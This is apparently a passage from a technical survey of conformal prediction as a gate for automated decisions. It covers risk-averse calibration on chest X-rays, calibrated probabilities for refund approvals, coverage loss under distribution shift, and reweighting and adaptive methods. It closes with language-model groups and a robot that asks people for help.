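P( u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X) ) ≥ 1 − α.

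The goal is to make the stated minimum as high as possible on average. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for α below 0.5, the best rule for a decision-maker who knows nothing about the truth beyond the prediction set is max-min, which takes the action whose lowest payoff over the answers in the set is highest. "Best" means the best result in the least favourable world consistent with the coverage guarantee.

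They tested this on chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and four actions. They drew up the following payoffs with the help of an AI system.

| Truth | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

For a set that contains pneumonia and COVID-19, the lowest payoffs are 0 for no action, 3 for antibiotics, 3 for quarantine and 7 for more tests. The rule selects more tests and gives a minimum payoff of 7.

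With these payoffs, if the set contains one diagnosis, the max-min rule selects the best action for that diagnosis. If it contains two or more, the rule selects more tests. This is the same as the singleton gate, with more tests as the way to defer. Different payoffs could justify acting on a larger set, as in the earlier example of asking the customer for documents.

Kiyani and colleagues also prove that a decision-maker with this goal can rely on prediction sets without doing any worse, as long as the sets are designed for the payoffs. Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, uses the model's probabilities to calculate how much guaranteed payoff each case would lose if its set had to be more reliable. It gives more coverage to cases that would lose little and less to those that would lose more, and uses calibration data to bring overall coverage to 1 − α. Because the optimal sets need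 not grow steadily as α falls, Kiyani and colleagues argue that methods built on a monotone risk, such as conformal risk control, generally miss the best policy for this goal.

In one test, a rule that calibrates the model's probabilities and takes the action with the highest expected payoff had a higher average payoff than Risk-Averse Calibration, but it chose no action for over 60 percent of the patients with COVID-19. Risk-Averse Calibration at α = 0.02 reduced that share to below 10 percent and lowered the average payoff by less than 5 percent. In a second test, on film recommendations at α = 0.05, it cut recommendations of films that users rated 1 or 2 by 75 percent and lowered the average payoff by 15 percent.

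The payoffs explain part of the COVID-19 result. If a patient has COVID-19 with probability p and is otherwise normal, the expected payoff is 10(1 − p) for no action and 4 + 4p for more tests. No action has the higher expected payoff until p reaches 43 percent. If missing a case of COVID-19 is a disaster, a payoff of 0 for it is too high. With a payoff of −100, more tests would have the higher expected payoff once p passed about 5 percent.

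The max-min rule has the opposite problem, since it ignores payoffs for answers outside the set. If the set contains only "normal", the rule chooses "no action" whether the payoff for missing a case of COVID-19 is 0 or −1,000. Its guarantee limits how often the payoff falls below the stated minimum, but not how far below it falls.

### A guarantee for each action

The guarantee of Risk-Averse Calibration averages over all actions. If most patients get more tests, which is safe, then no action could fail far more often than α. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, therefore require the minimum payoff to hold for every action separately:

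P( u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X) | a(X) = a ) ≥ 1 − α for every action a.

The retailer could handle domestic and foreign parcels separately because it knew the groups in advance. Here each group is the set of cases that receive a particular action, so the groups change whenever the thresholds do. Zhu and colleagues therefore fit all the thresholds together.

1. Give each action its own threshold. A higher threshold leads to larger sets among the cases that receive that action.
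2. For each calibration case and each action, calculate how high the threshold would have to be for the set to contain the truth. This is the nonconformity score for that action.
3. For a new case, try each candidate answer in turn as if it were the truth, add it to the calibration data, and fit the thresholds by quantile regression, as in the method for overlapping groups.
4. Keep the candidates that fall within the sets given by their own fitted thresholds, and apply the max-min rule to the result.

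The stated theorem guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α for each action if the cases are exchangeable and the list of actions is finite. The proof has two weak points. First, it conditions on the action implied by the thresholds fitted for the true answer. The system acts on a final set that combines a different fit for each candidate answer, so its action can differ from the one in the proof. Second, the proof relies on a balance at the minimum of the regression penalty, which may not hold because the penalty can jump when a case switches from one action to another. With thousands of calibration cases, the fits for different candidates should be close, so the first problem is probably small.

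Zhu and colleagues used the same X-rays and payoffs, with α = 0.05 and 4,234 test images. The table compares their method with Risk-Averse Calibration. A critical error here is a harmful action for a patient who needed care.

| | Risk-Averse Calibration (2025) | Guarantee for each action (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical errors | 3.99% | 0.35% |
| No action | 30.9% | 4.9% |
| Antibiotics | 0.7% | 1.1% |
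| Quarantine | 0% | 2.7% |
| More tests | 68.4% | 91.3% |
| Average number of diagnoses in the set | 3.25 | 3.37 |

The new method made less than a tenth as many critical errors. Zhu and colleagues argue that this does not come from excessive caution, because the sets grew by only 3.7 percent. But the actions changed much more. The share of patients who got no action fell by more than four fifths, and nine in ten now got more tests. A rule that tested everyone would never leave a sick patient without care. The experiment shows that the method can make decisions safer for patients it does not send for more tests, but here that was only about one patient in ten.

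Zhu and colleagues report that only their method had valid coverage for every action. But in a separate stress test on one rare action, its coverage was 92.7 percent, below the 95 percent target but above the older method's 87.1 percent. It may be hard to do much better for rare actions because they provide few calibration cases.

The set-based approach can also be more cautious than the goal requires. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a specialised action that is excellent for a few easy cases and poor elsewhere, and a default that is moderately good everywhere. A policy that didn't have to work through sets could reserve the specialised action for the easy cases. The set-based method must guarantee coverage among the cases where its own sets lead to that action, so cases near the boundary may force it to use larger sets or fall back on the default. In the 2025 version, where the guarantee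 covers all actions together, working through sets doesn't add this caution.

### When a calibrated probability does better

Most decision-makers care about more than the worst case. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that it is unclear how coverage relates to a decision-maker's goals. A prediction set lists possible answers without indicating which are more probable, so someone who wants the best result on average has no single correct way to use it.

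Hullman and colleagues describe several ways people might use a prediction set. They might check whether it contains their own first guess, treat all its answers as equally probable, or combine it with what they knew beforehand. Suppose three diagnoses A, B and C have prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a 95 percent prediction set contains B and C. A person who treats the answers in the set as equally probable gives each 50 percent. A person who keeps the prior proportions and reserves 5 percent for A gives B about 63 percent and C about 32 percent. These two people could reasonably choose different treatments. Hullman and colleagues consider a third option, the max-min rule, reasonable for some medical decisions, but the rule follows from an attitude to risk and not from the set itself.

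A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the event happens, so that the event happens in 8 percent of the cases to which the model gives a probability of 8 percent. If a model is calibrated, the costs are known, and the model's output is the only information available, the best choice on average is the action with the lowest expected cost under the model's probabilities.

Suppose a reviewer costs the retailer $4 per request and always spots fraud, while a fraudulent refund costs the full amount. The assistant should then approve a refund if

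probability of fraud × amount < $4.

The break-even probability of fraud is 20 percent for a $20 kettle and 0.4 percent for a $1,000 camera. If both requests have an 8 percent probability of fraud, the assistant should approve the kettle and send the camera to a reviewer, because approving the camera would cost $80 on average. A conformal gate with the score 1 − p(y | x) and a threshold of 0.60 gives both requests the set {honest} and approves both. The retailer could lower α until the camera went to a reviewer, but then the kettle would go too. It could also set a different α for each price range, but it would have to derive each α from the costs, which it could instead combine directly with the probability of fraud.

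Hullman and colleagues stress that the argument for using a calibrated probability depends on whether anyone else has relevant information. If a reviewer has spoken to the customer, a probability that ignores the conversation can lead to a worse decision than the reviewer would have made alone. This affects deferred cases more than automated ones. The argument is strongest when the assistant acts by itself, because nobody adds private information.

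Calibration is the harder condition to meet. As the tests of stated confidence showed, the probability a language model states can be far from the true rate. The data needed to recalibrate the probabilities of many possible answers at once grows exponentially with the number of answers, though a single yes-or-no question such as fraud is much easier. Hullman and colleagues note that small errors need not cause large losses, because standard measures of calibration error also limit how much a decision-maker can lose by trusting the probabilities. But the camera decision depends on telling a 0.4 percent risk from a slightly higher one, which is hard because 1,000 requests at that level would contain only about four frauds. When the retailer cannot estimate such a probability or quantify the harm, using Learn then Test to limit the error rate among actions is more practical.

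### What each guarantee averages over

Every guarantee in the table is an average over a group of cases, so none gives the probability that the system is right about a specific input.

| Method | What it controls | Cases it averages over | Calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | how often the set misses the truth | all new cases | average over draws |
| Selection-conditional coverage | how often the set misses the truth | new cases that the rule selects | average over draws |
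| Conformal selection | share of bad answers among those accepted | batches of new cases, counting empty batches as zero | average over draws |
| Conformal risk control | a loss that never rises as the gate tightens | all new cases | average over draws |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets | a risk that never rises as the gate tightens | all new cases | holds for at least 1 − δ of draws |
| Learn then Test, as used here | error rate among actions | new cases on which the system acts | holds for at least 1 − δ of draws |
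| Risk-Averse Calibration | how often the payoff falls below the stated minimum | all new cases | average over draws |
| Guarantee for each action | how often the payoff falls below the stated minimum | new cases that receive the same action | average over draws |
| Calibrated probability | gap between stated and actual frequency | new cases with the same stated probability | depends on the calibration method |

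## What happens to the guarantee when deployment differs from calibration?

All the conformal guarantees so far assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. This assumption fails if the retailer's parcels, customers or returns policy change. Larger changes can reduce coverage more.

Statisticians measure that size with the total variation distance. For two distributions P and Q, it is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event A:

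d(P, Q) = max over A of | P(A) − Q(A) |.

The distance is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they do not overlap. Suppose the retailer calibrated its parcel forecasts on half domestic and half foreign parcels, and foreign parcels now make up 80 percent. Nothing has changed within each group. The probability that a parcel goes abroad rose from 0.50 to 0.80, and no other event's probability changed by more, so the distance is 0.30.

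If the calibration cases come from P and the new case comes from Q, then

P( Y ∈ C(X) ) ≥ 1 − α − d(P, Q).

For a case from P, the set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. Switching to Q can lower the probability of any event by at most d(P, Q), so for a case from Q the set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α − d(P, Q).

For the retailer, coverage can't fall below 60 percent. It falls only to 84 percent, because the interval of plus or minus 3.85 days still covers 80 percent of foreign parcels. Coverage would fall by the full 30 points only if the shift replaced cases that the sets covered with cases that they miss. This could happen if a new kind of fraud, which the model always classifies as honest, replaced 30 percent of the requests.

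A shift can raise the error rate among actions by more than it raises the overall error rate. Before the shift, the error rate among actions is at most α/P(singleton), where P(singleton) is the share of prediction sets that contain exactly one label. If the deployment distribution is a distance d from the calibration distribution, this limit becomes (α + d)/P(singleton). With α = 0.10 and 60 percent singletons both before and after the shift, a distance of d = 0.30 raises the limit from 16.7 to 66.7 percent.

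The retailer can rarely calculate d, because that requires knowing both distributions, including the right answers. Measured losses give a better idea of what happens in practice.

### Kidney patients in a second hospital

In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five classifiers to detect chronic kidney disease, using records of 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India. On held-out patients from that hospital, all five ranked every patient with the disease above every patient without it. Eniolade calibrated prediction sets to a target of 90 percent coverage on 60 of the Vellore patients, then applied them to 97 patients from a hospital in Boston.

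The last column of the table follows from the other figures. No set in Boston contained both labels, so every set with the right label contained only that label.

| Model | Coverage, Vellore | Coverage, Boston | Singletons, Boston | Wrong among singletons, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80.3% | 23.7% | 100% | 76% |
| Random forest | 96.7% | 20.6% | 80.4% | 74% |
| XGBoost | 96.7% | 22.7% | 47.4% | 52% |
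| Support-vector machine | 91.8% | 21.6% | 93.8% | 77% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 24.7% | 99.0% | 75% |

A gate built on any of these models would have been wrong more than half the times it acted. For three of the five models, the share of singletons stayed about the same or rose, so monitoring only how often the gate deferred would not have revealed the problem. There was some warning with XGBoost, since more than half of its prediction sets in Boston were empty.

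The disease was less common in Boston (23.7 percent of patients, against 62.5 percent in the Indian data), but this explains only part of the loss of coverage. If that had been the only difference between the two groups, the total variation distance would have been 0.39, and coverage could have fallen by at most 39 points. It fell by at least 56. The Boston data also lacked seven of the 24 inputs, which Eniolade filled in with typical values from the Indian training data. Logistic regression's coverage in Boston equals the share of patients with the disease, as it would if the model had labelled everyone sick.

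Eniolade calls this a stress test, not an external validation. The Boston records are a small demonstration sample, and a hospital would hopefully not deploy a model with seven inputs missing, so the size of the drop is probably a poor estimate of what a typical move between hospitals would cause.

### Photographs and sketches

Under a milder shift, average coverage can stay close to the target while coverage for some classes falls to zero. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (Sharma and Dutta, 2026) examines the vision-language model families CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. These models score how well an image matches a text, so they can sort images into any list of named classes without further training. Sharma and Dutta calibrated on about 25,000 ordinary photographs in 1,000 classes, then tested on sketches of the same classes, about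 50 per class. Their score summed the probabilities from the most likely class down to the correct one.

With a target of 90 percent, average coverage on the sketches was about 86 percent for all three families. But 10 to 12 percent of the classes had coverage below 70 percent, and the worst had zero. A class with 50 images and true coverage of 90 percent would almost never fall below 70 percent by chance. Sharma and Dutta also report that 41 to 44 percent of classes were below 90 percent, but this is weaker evidence because about 38 percent would be below 90 percent by chance alone.

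The average stayed high because of the images that the models classified correctly. The prediction set contained the right class 97 to 99 percent of the time when the top guess was right, but 65 to 75 percent of the time when it was wrong. Coverage therefore fell most for classes whose sketches the models mostly misclassified.

None of the measurements Sharma and Dutta made on photographs reliably predicted which classes would have low or high coverage on sketches. Across classes, coverage on sketches had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with accuracy on sketches, but at most 0.19 with accuracy, confidence or coverage on photographs. They note that a more elaborate predictor might do better.

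This also makes separate thresholds for each class ineffective. On photographs, they raised coverage in the worst class from about 20 percent to just over 50 percent. On sketches, worst-class coverage stayed at zero, because the threshold a class needed for photographs was almost unrelated to the one it needed for sketches. Sharma and Dutta tried several other repairs, and the table gives their results for CLIP.

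| Method | What it needs from the new setting | Average coverage | Worst class | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold from photographs | nothing | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| Thresholds per class from photographs | nothing | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
| Matching old and new scores (Conf-OT) | unlabelled sketches | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
| Thresholds per class from sketches | labelled sketches of every class | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

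Only labelled sketches helped the worst class, and they are expensive. Fifteen labels per class, or 15,000 in total, raised its coverage to about 53 percent. A finite threshold at α = 0.10 requires at least nine cases, so five or fewer labels per class are not enough. A stricter target did not replace the labels either. With a target of 99.9 percent, coverage of CLIP's worst class reached 31 percent, and the prediction sets contained an average of 453 of the 1,000 classes.

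Newer or larger models may not solve the problem. When Sharma and Dutta used larger versions, accuracy on sketches rose (from 48 to 61 percent for CLIP), but 10 to 13 percent of classes still had coverage below 70 percent. All the models came from the same three families, so the result may not extend to other designs.

Deferring on large sets did help. When the gate kept only images whose sets had at most five classes, it kept 47 to 74 percent of the images, and coverage among those was 88 to 90 percent. No theorem guarantees this result, because the gate selects images by the size of their sets.

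*Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) uses a gate to defer unfamiliar images and sets separate thresholds for classes with poor coverage on validation data. If the shift changes which classes are hard, as it did with the sketches, validation images from the old hospital would lead to separate thresholds for the wrong classes. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) instead estimates how likely the old model is to be right on each new case, and enlarges the prediction sets where the model is less reliable.

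### Reweighting the calibration cases

If the retailer knows how its mix of parcels has changed, it can correct the threshold without collecting new delivery times. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, developed weighted conformal prediction for this purpose. Covariate shift means that different inputs arrive, but the distribution of the right answer for any given input stays the same. The method counts a calibration case more heavily if cases like it have become more common:

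w(x) = new density of x / old density of x.

The procedure for a new parcel takes three steps.

1. Compute w for each of the n calibration parcels and for the new one.
2. Divide each weight by the total, so that all n + 1 weights add up to 1.
3. Go through the calibration scores from the smallest upwards, adding their weights. The threshold is the score at which the sum reaches 1 − α. If the sum never gets there, the set contains every answer.

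The new parcel's weight counts towards the total but not towards the sum in step 3. With equal weights, the procedure is ordinary split conformal prediction.

Foreign parcels went from 50 to 80 percent of the retailer's parcels, so each foreign calibration parcel has a weight of 0.80/0.50 = 1.6 and each domestic one has a weight of 0.20/0.50 = 0.4. A foreign parcel therefore counts as much as four domestic ones. With plenty of data, the interval widens from ±3.85 days to ±4.60 days, and coverage returns to 90 percent.

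Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test data so that some inputs became more common, and repeated this 5,000 times. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 82.2 percent of the shifted cases on average. With the true weights, average coverage was 90.8 percent, but coverage varied more between trials than it had without a shift.

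The reason is that a few heavily weighted cases do most of the work. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of calibration cases is

(Σ w)² / Σ w².

If the retailer has 50 domestic and 50 foreign calibration parcels, this gives 74 instead of 100. In a more extreme case, one calibration parcel in 100 went by sea, but half of all new parcels do. A new sea parcel then carries a third of the total weight. The calibration parcels carry the other two thirds, which is less than the required 90 percent, so the interval is infinite. If no calibration parcel had gone by sea, the ratio would be undefined and the guarantee would not apply.

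A retailer that already has separate thresholds for domestic and foreign parcels doesn't need weights for this shift. Each group has 90 percent coverage, so any mix of them does too. Angelopoulos and colleagues note more generally that coverage at every input would hold under any covariate shift, and coverage in every class would hold under any change in how common the classes are. The class thresholds failed on the sketches because the images within each class had changed.

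Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe weights for label shift, where the classes become more or less common but the cases within each class look the same. If fraud doubles from 8 to 16 percent of requests, each fraudulent calibration request has a weight of 2 and each honest one a weight of 0.91. Nobody knows the new request's class, so the procedure gives it the weight of whichever class it is testing.

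### Misspecification returns through the weights

The parcel weights were easy to find because only one yes-or-no property had changed. For free-text refund requests, the retailer would have to estimate the ratio of two densities over all possible texts. A common way is to train a classifier to tell old requests from new ones and convert its probabilities into ratios, but this classifier is a model that can be wrong too.

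Suppose the retailer uses estimated weights ŵ, computed from data outside the calibration set and scaled to average 1 over the old distribution. These weights are exactly right for an imaginary world in which the density of new inputs is ŵ(x) times the old density, so coverage there is at least 1 − α. The total variation distance between that world and the real one is half the average error in the weights, which gives

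P( Y ∈ C(X) ) ≥ 1 − α − ½ E| ŵ(X) − w(X) |,

where the average on the right is over the old inputs.

If the retailer believes that foreign parcels make up 65 percent of the new mix when they actually make up 80 percent, it uses weights of 1.3 and 0.7 instead of 1.6 and 0.4. Each weight is off by 0.3, so the guaranteed coverage falls by 15 points to 75 percent. Actual coverage would be about 88 percent, still better than the 84 percent without weights.

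Ordinary conformal prediction doesn't need a correct model. Weighted conformal prediction also works with any model of the answers, but it needs a good model of how the inputs have changed, and it relies on the covariate shift assumption. If a customs strike doubles delivery times abroad while the mix of parcels stays the same, all the weights are 1 and weighting changes nothing. The retailer can discover the change only from new delivery times, and once it has enough of those it can recalibrate.

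### Weights chosen in advance

If the retailer can't say what has changed but expects recent cases to be more relevant, it can choose weights by age. Barber, Candès and colleagues analyse such weights in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022). The weights must not depend on the data, and no calibration case may have a larger weight than the new case. After scaling them to add up to 1, coverage is at least

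1 − α − Σ wᵢ dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the whole dataset as it is and the same dataset with calibration case i and the new case swapped. If the cases are exchangeable, swapping changes nothing, so every dᵢ is zero and the full guarantee holds for any choice of weights.

For independent cases, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two cases. Suppose that distance grows by 0.01 with every month of age, and the retailer has a year of calibration data, spread evenly over the months. With equal weights, the average case is 6.5 months old, and coverage can fall by up to 13 percentage points. If the weight halves with each month of age, the weighted average age is 2 months, and coverage can fall by up to 4 points. But the twelve months of data then count as only about three, by the rule of thumb above.

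The retailer doesn't know the distances, so it can't compute this bound. It can still use the bound to compare weighting schemes under different guesses about the speed of change. Unlike estimated density ratios, the bound also covers changes in the right answers, such as longer delivery times after a strike.

### Adjusting α after every outcome

A system that learns the right answer soon after each prediction can correct itself. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, propose replacing the fixed α with a level αₜ that changes after every case:

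αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer in round t and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.10 and the paper's γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and makes the next set larger. A hit raises αₜ by 0.0005 and makes the next set smaller, so nine hits cancel out one miss.

They prove that, for any sequence of cases and any model,

| (misses in T rounds)/T − α | ≤ ( max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ ) / (Tγ).

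The proof relies on αₜ staying between −γ and 1 + γ. When αₜ falls below 0, the set contains every answer, so the next round is a hit and αₜ rises. When αₜ goes above 1, the set is empty, so the next round is a miss and αₜ falls. Because αₜ is bounded and each hit or miss moves it by a fixed amount, the number of misses stays close to αT.

With α₁ = 0.10, the right-hand side is 181/T, so the bound guarantees a miss rate within 18 percentage points of the target after 1,000 rounds and within 1.8 after 10,000. A larger step tightens the bound but makes the sets less stable. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row take αₜ from 0.10 to −0.035, and for about the next seven rounds every set contains every possible answer.

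Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock-market volatility, using a model refitted to the previous 1,250 trading days. With a fixed α, coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae fell well below 90 percent during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive version, coverage over two-year windows varied no more than expected by chance. Gibbs and Candès chose the four stocks in their main comparison because the fixed version had clearly failed on them, but the adaptive version did well on all 12 stocks they examined.

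### What long-run coverage allows

The long-run guarantee is weak because it needs no assumption about the data. A procedure can meet it while ignoring its inputs, for example by returning every possible answer for nine rounds, returning an empty set on the tenth, and repeating. With α = 0.10, its miss rate after T rounds is within 0.9/T of the target, which easily satisfies the bound. A singleton gate built on this procedure would never act, because no set contains exactly one answer.

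If the procedure returned a single wrong label every tenth time instead of an empty set, the miss rate would be the same, but every action would be wrong.

*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) points out that the updates depend only on the sequence of hits and misses. This makes it easy to improve the prediction sets without losing the guarantee, but it also means that uninformative sets can satisfy the guarantee.

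The method can behave a little like this by itself. Angelopoulos and colleagues study a close relative that adjusts the threshold directly instead of adjusting α. With a constant step size, the probability of coverage gets close to 0 and close to 1 infinitely often, even when all cases are independent draws from one source. The theorem doesn't establish how frequent these extremes are, and they may be rare when the steps are small. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate and the model stabilizes, the probability of coverage in each round converges to 1 − α. But a gate with shrinking steps reacts more slowly to a shift that comes late.

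Gibbs and Candès also wanted good coverage over short periods. Their 2021 result for this required a known amount of shift, data from a hidden Markov model (a kind of random process) and a prediction model that is never refitted. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removes all three requirements. Its method bounds how far αₜ is from the best level over any stretch of time, which limits the loss of coverage if the scores vary smoothly.

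A bigger obstacle for a gate is that updating αₜ requires an outcome in every round. The retailer learns the right answer when a reviewer handles a request, but nobody checks the requests on which the assistant acted. Updating αₜ from the reviewed requests alone would not meet this requirement.

Suppose the assistant sorts requests into "honest" and "fraudulent", acts on every singleton, and uses a model whose top-ranked label is right 80 percent of the time. At α = 0.10, the sets for deferred requests all contain both labels, so they never miss, and each reviewed request raises αₜ by 0.0005. After about 200 reviews, αₜ reaches 0.20 and the threshold has dropped to 0.5, where every set is a singleton. If the threshold falls below 0.5, empty sets appear, and these count as misses and raise the threshold again. The assistant eventually acts on nearly every request and gets one in five wrong,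 but the reviewed cases don't reveal these errors.

To avoid this, the retailer would have to send some requests to a reviewer at random, including ones the assistant would have acted on. Delays cause a similar problem. In the lung-cancer audit, the outcome took two years to arrive, so thousands of patients could pass through a gate before its first correction.

### When the system chooses its own inputs

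A system's own actions can also cause a shift. Suppose the retailer advertises in the countries with the shortest delivery forecasts. Some of these countries do have fast delivery, but others just had a few fast deliveries in the data by chance. The next parcels then go disproportionately to countries where the forecast is too optimistic.

In ordinary covariate shift, the new distribution of inputs is fixed in advance, but here it depends on the data the retailer happened to collect. Clara Fannjiang and colleagues named this feedback covariate shift in 2022, and *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) builds on their work. The same shift occurs in the earlier search for better molecules, where the results so far determine which molecule comes next.

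Reweighting still works, but the weights are more complicated. For each calibration case, the method has to compute how likely the system would have been to choose its input if that case had been the new one and the rest had been the system's data. This may require refitting the model many times.

This problem is easier than an outside shift in one respect, because the retailer wrote the rule that picks the countries. It can therefore calculate the probabilities instead of estimating them, provided the rule involves some randomness. A rule that always picks the single best option gives zero probability to everything else, and most calibration cases then have no weight. The relation between inputs and answers must also stay the same. If the advertising brings in so many orders that local couriers fall behind, the weights don't correct for that change.

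### When people adapt to the rule

Customers can also change what they submit in response to the gate. If the assistant tends to approve requests with a photo, people who want to cheat will attach one. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) handles this by calibrating on the worst input each person might submit.

The retailer lists the ways people might alter their requests, including no change at all. For each calibration request, it applies every alteration, computes the score of the right answer each time, and keeps the highest. It then sets the threshold from these highest scores in the usual way. For example, the model might give a fraudulent request a 70 percent probability of fraud as written, 50 percent with a photo added, and 25 percent with wording copied from approved requests. The scores are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.75, so the retailer keeps 0.75 for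 this request.

If D is the list of alterations, the result is

P( Y ∈ C(Δ(X)) for every Δ in D ) ≥ 1 − α.

The sets must be larger than before, so more requests go to a reviewer. The guarantee is still an average over all requests, so it could hold even if the sets missed every fraud. Csillag and colleagues give a version with a separate guarantee for each class, which the retailer would need.

The method assumes that an alteration doesn't change the right answer. This is reasonable when a fraudster adds a photo, but it would be wrong when a customer who is asked for documents finds the receipt and turns out to deserve the refund.

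The list must also contain roughly what people will do, so the retailer needs a fairly good model of its customers, though it no longer needs a correct model of refunds. Csillag and colleagues suggest deriving the list from what people would gain and lose by each change, or simulating people's behaviour, possibly with a language model. If the true response Δ* is not on the list, coverage can fall by as much as the average total variation distance between Δ*(X) and the closest listed response. This bound is useless for deterministic alterations, because two fixed texts that differ in one word are at distance 1, the maximum. Csillag and colleagues therefore recommend random alterations.

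### Models that read other models' answers

A shift can also occur when the questions and the people stay the same. Language models increasingly work in groups, where each can read what the others have written. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated models that answered alone, then measured coverage after the models had seen other answers.

The experiment used two sets of multiple-choice questions and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The score was 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer, and all four models shared one threshold. In the second round, each model received the same question again, along with an invented conversation in which other models gave their answers.

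| What the model saw | Coverage (target 90%) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 90.0% |
| Others who disagreed with each other | about 94% |
| Others who all gave the right answer | about 94% |
| Others who all gave the same wrong answer | 73.9% |

In one run, the wrong answers removed the right answer from the prediction set in 19.8 percent of cases and added it in 3.2 percent, a net loss of 16.6 points of coverage. When each model had its own threshold, coverage stayed at 90 percent for Gemma but fell to 74 percent for Mistral, 72 percent for Llama and 61 percent for Qwen.

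Weighted conformal prediction can't correct for this change in the probability that the model gives to the right answer for a given question. Its weights compare how common each question is in deployment with how common it was in calibration. The questions are identical here, so every weight is 1 and the weighted threshold is the same as the ordinary one.

Counting the conversation as part of the input instead would make the change a shift in the inputs, but the ratio of new to old densities wouldn't exist, because no calibration case contained a conversation. The retailer with no sea parcels had the same problem. Hu and Su argue that even with some conversations in the calibration data, there may be no stable distribution to compare with, because whoever controls the other models' messages can change them at any time.

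Calibrating under the conditions of use restores coverage. Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities into one predictor and recalibrated it on questions with unanimous wrong answers attached. Coverage returned to 90.0 percent, and the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. A gate that acts only when the set contains one option would then have acted on 3.6 percent of questions, down from 44.6 percent when the models answered alone. Most of that fall came from the wrong answers, which had already reduced the share to 9.2 percent under the old threshold.

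The experiment shows how far coverage can fall, but not how often this happens in real groups of models. The conversations were invented, and coverage fell only when the other answers were unanimously wrong. The four models were small, but coverage also fell, to 63 percent, for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. A retailer whose assistant reads notes from other assistants could calibrate on requests with real notes attached. The guarantee would then hold for as long as the mix of right and wrong notes stayed the same.

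## How have conformal gates performed with robots, language models and agents?

Several research groups have built complete systems around a conformal gate or a similar mechanism, and measured how often the system acts and how often it is wrong. An early example is KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help*.

### A robot that asks for help

KnowNo uses a language model to plan what a robot does next. In one example, a person tells the robot to "place the bowl in the microwave", but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal. The system handles each step as follows.

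1. The language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, and writes four possible next steps. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The language model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives to each letter becomes that option's probability. Scoring the written-out steps directly works poorly, because the probability of a text depends heavily on its length.
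3. The prediction set contains every option whose probability reaches the conformal cutoff.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a person picks the right option from the set, or stops the robot if the right option is missing.

If the set contains the right option, the task succeeds, because either the robot acts on that option or the person picks it. Coverage of 90 percent therefore guarantees a task success rate of at least 90 percent.

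Ren and colleagues wanted this to hold for their particular calibration set, so they used the Beta law instead of the guarantee that averages over calibration sets. With 400 calibration cases, a 99 percent chance that the success rate exceeds 90 percent requires a threshold at the 374th smallest score, rather than the 361st given by the ordinary formula.

In tests with simulated and real robots, KnowNo needed 10 to 24 percent less human help than the methods it was compared with, some of which relied on several models or extensive tuning of the prompt.

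The success rate includes tasks that succeeded only because a person helped, so it doesn't limit the error rate when the robot acts alone. The guarantee also assumes that the person always chooses correctly. It covers only the choice of step, so it doesn't account for a robot that chooses the right bowl but drops it.

Most household tasks take several steps, and what the robot does at one step changes what it sees at the next, so the steps are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore treated each whole task as one calibration case. They based its score on the lowest probability the model gave to the right option at any step. If the right options in a three-step task had probabilities of 0.90, 0.55 and 0.80, the task's score would be based on 0.55.

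The robot then applies the resulting cutoff at every step. If the lowest of the three probabilities reaches the cutoff, all three do, so the sets contain the right option at every step in at least 90 percent of tasks. The calibration tasks record only what the robot sees after correct steps. Deployment matches this until a set first omits the right option, and the task counts as a failure from then on.

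Work from 2026 applies the idea to language models that answer questions, with no robot involved. A person still takes over when the evidence for an answer is too weak, but the models either debate each other or keep learning while in use.

### When debating models agree on a wrong answer

Language models often reason better when several exchange arguments, and a common rule is to accept an answer once they all agree. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether a conformal gate is a safer rule, using a system they call Conformal Social Choice.

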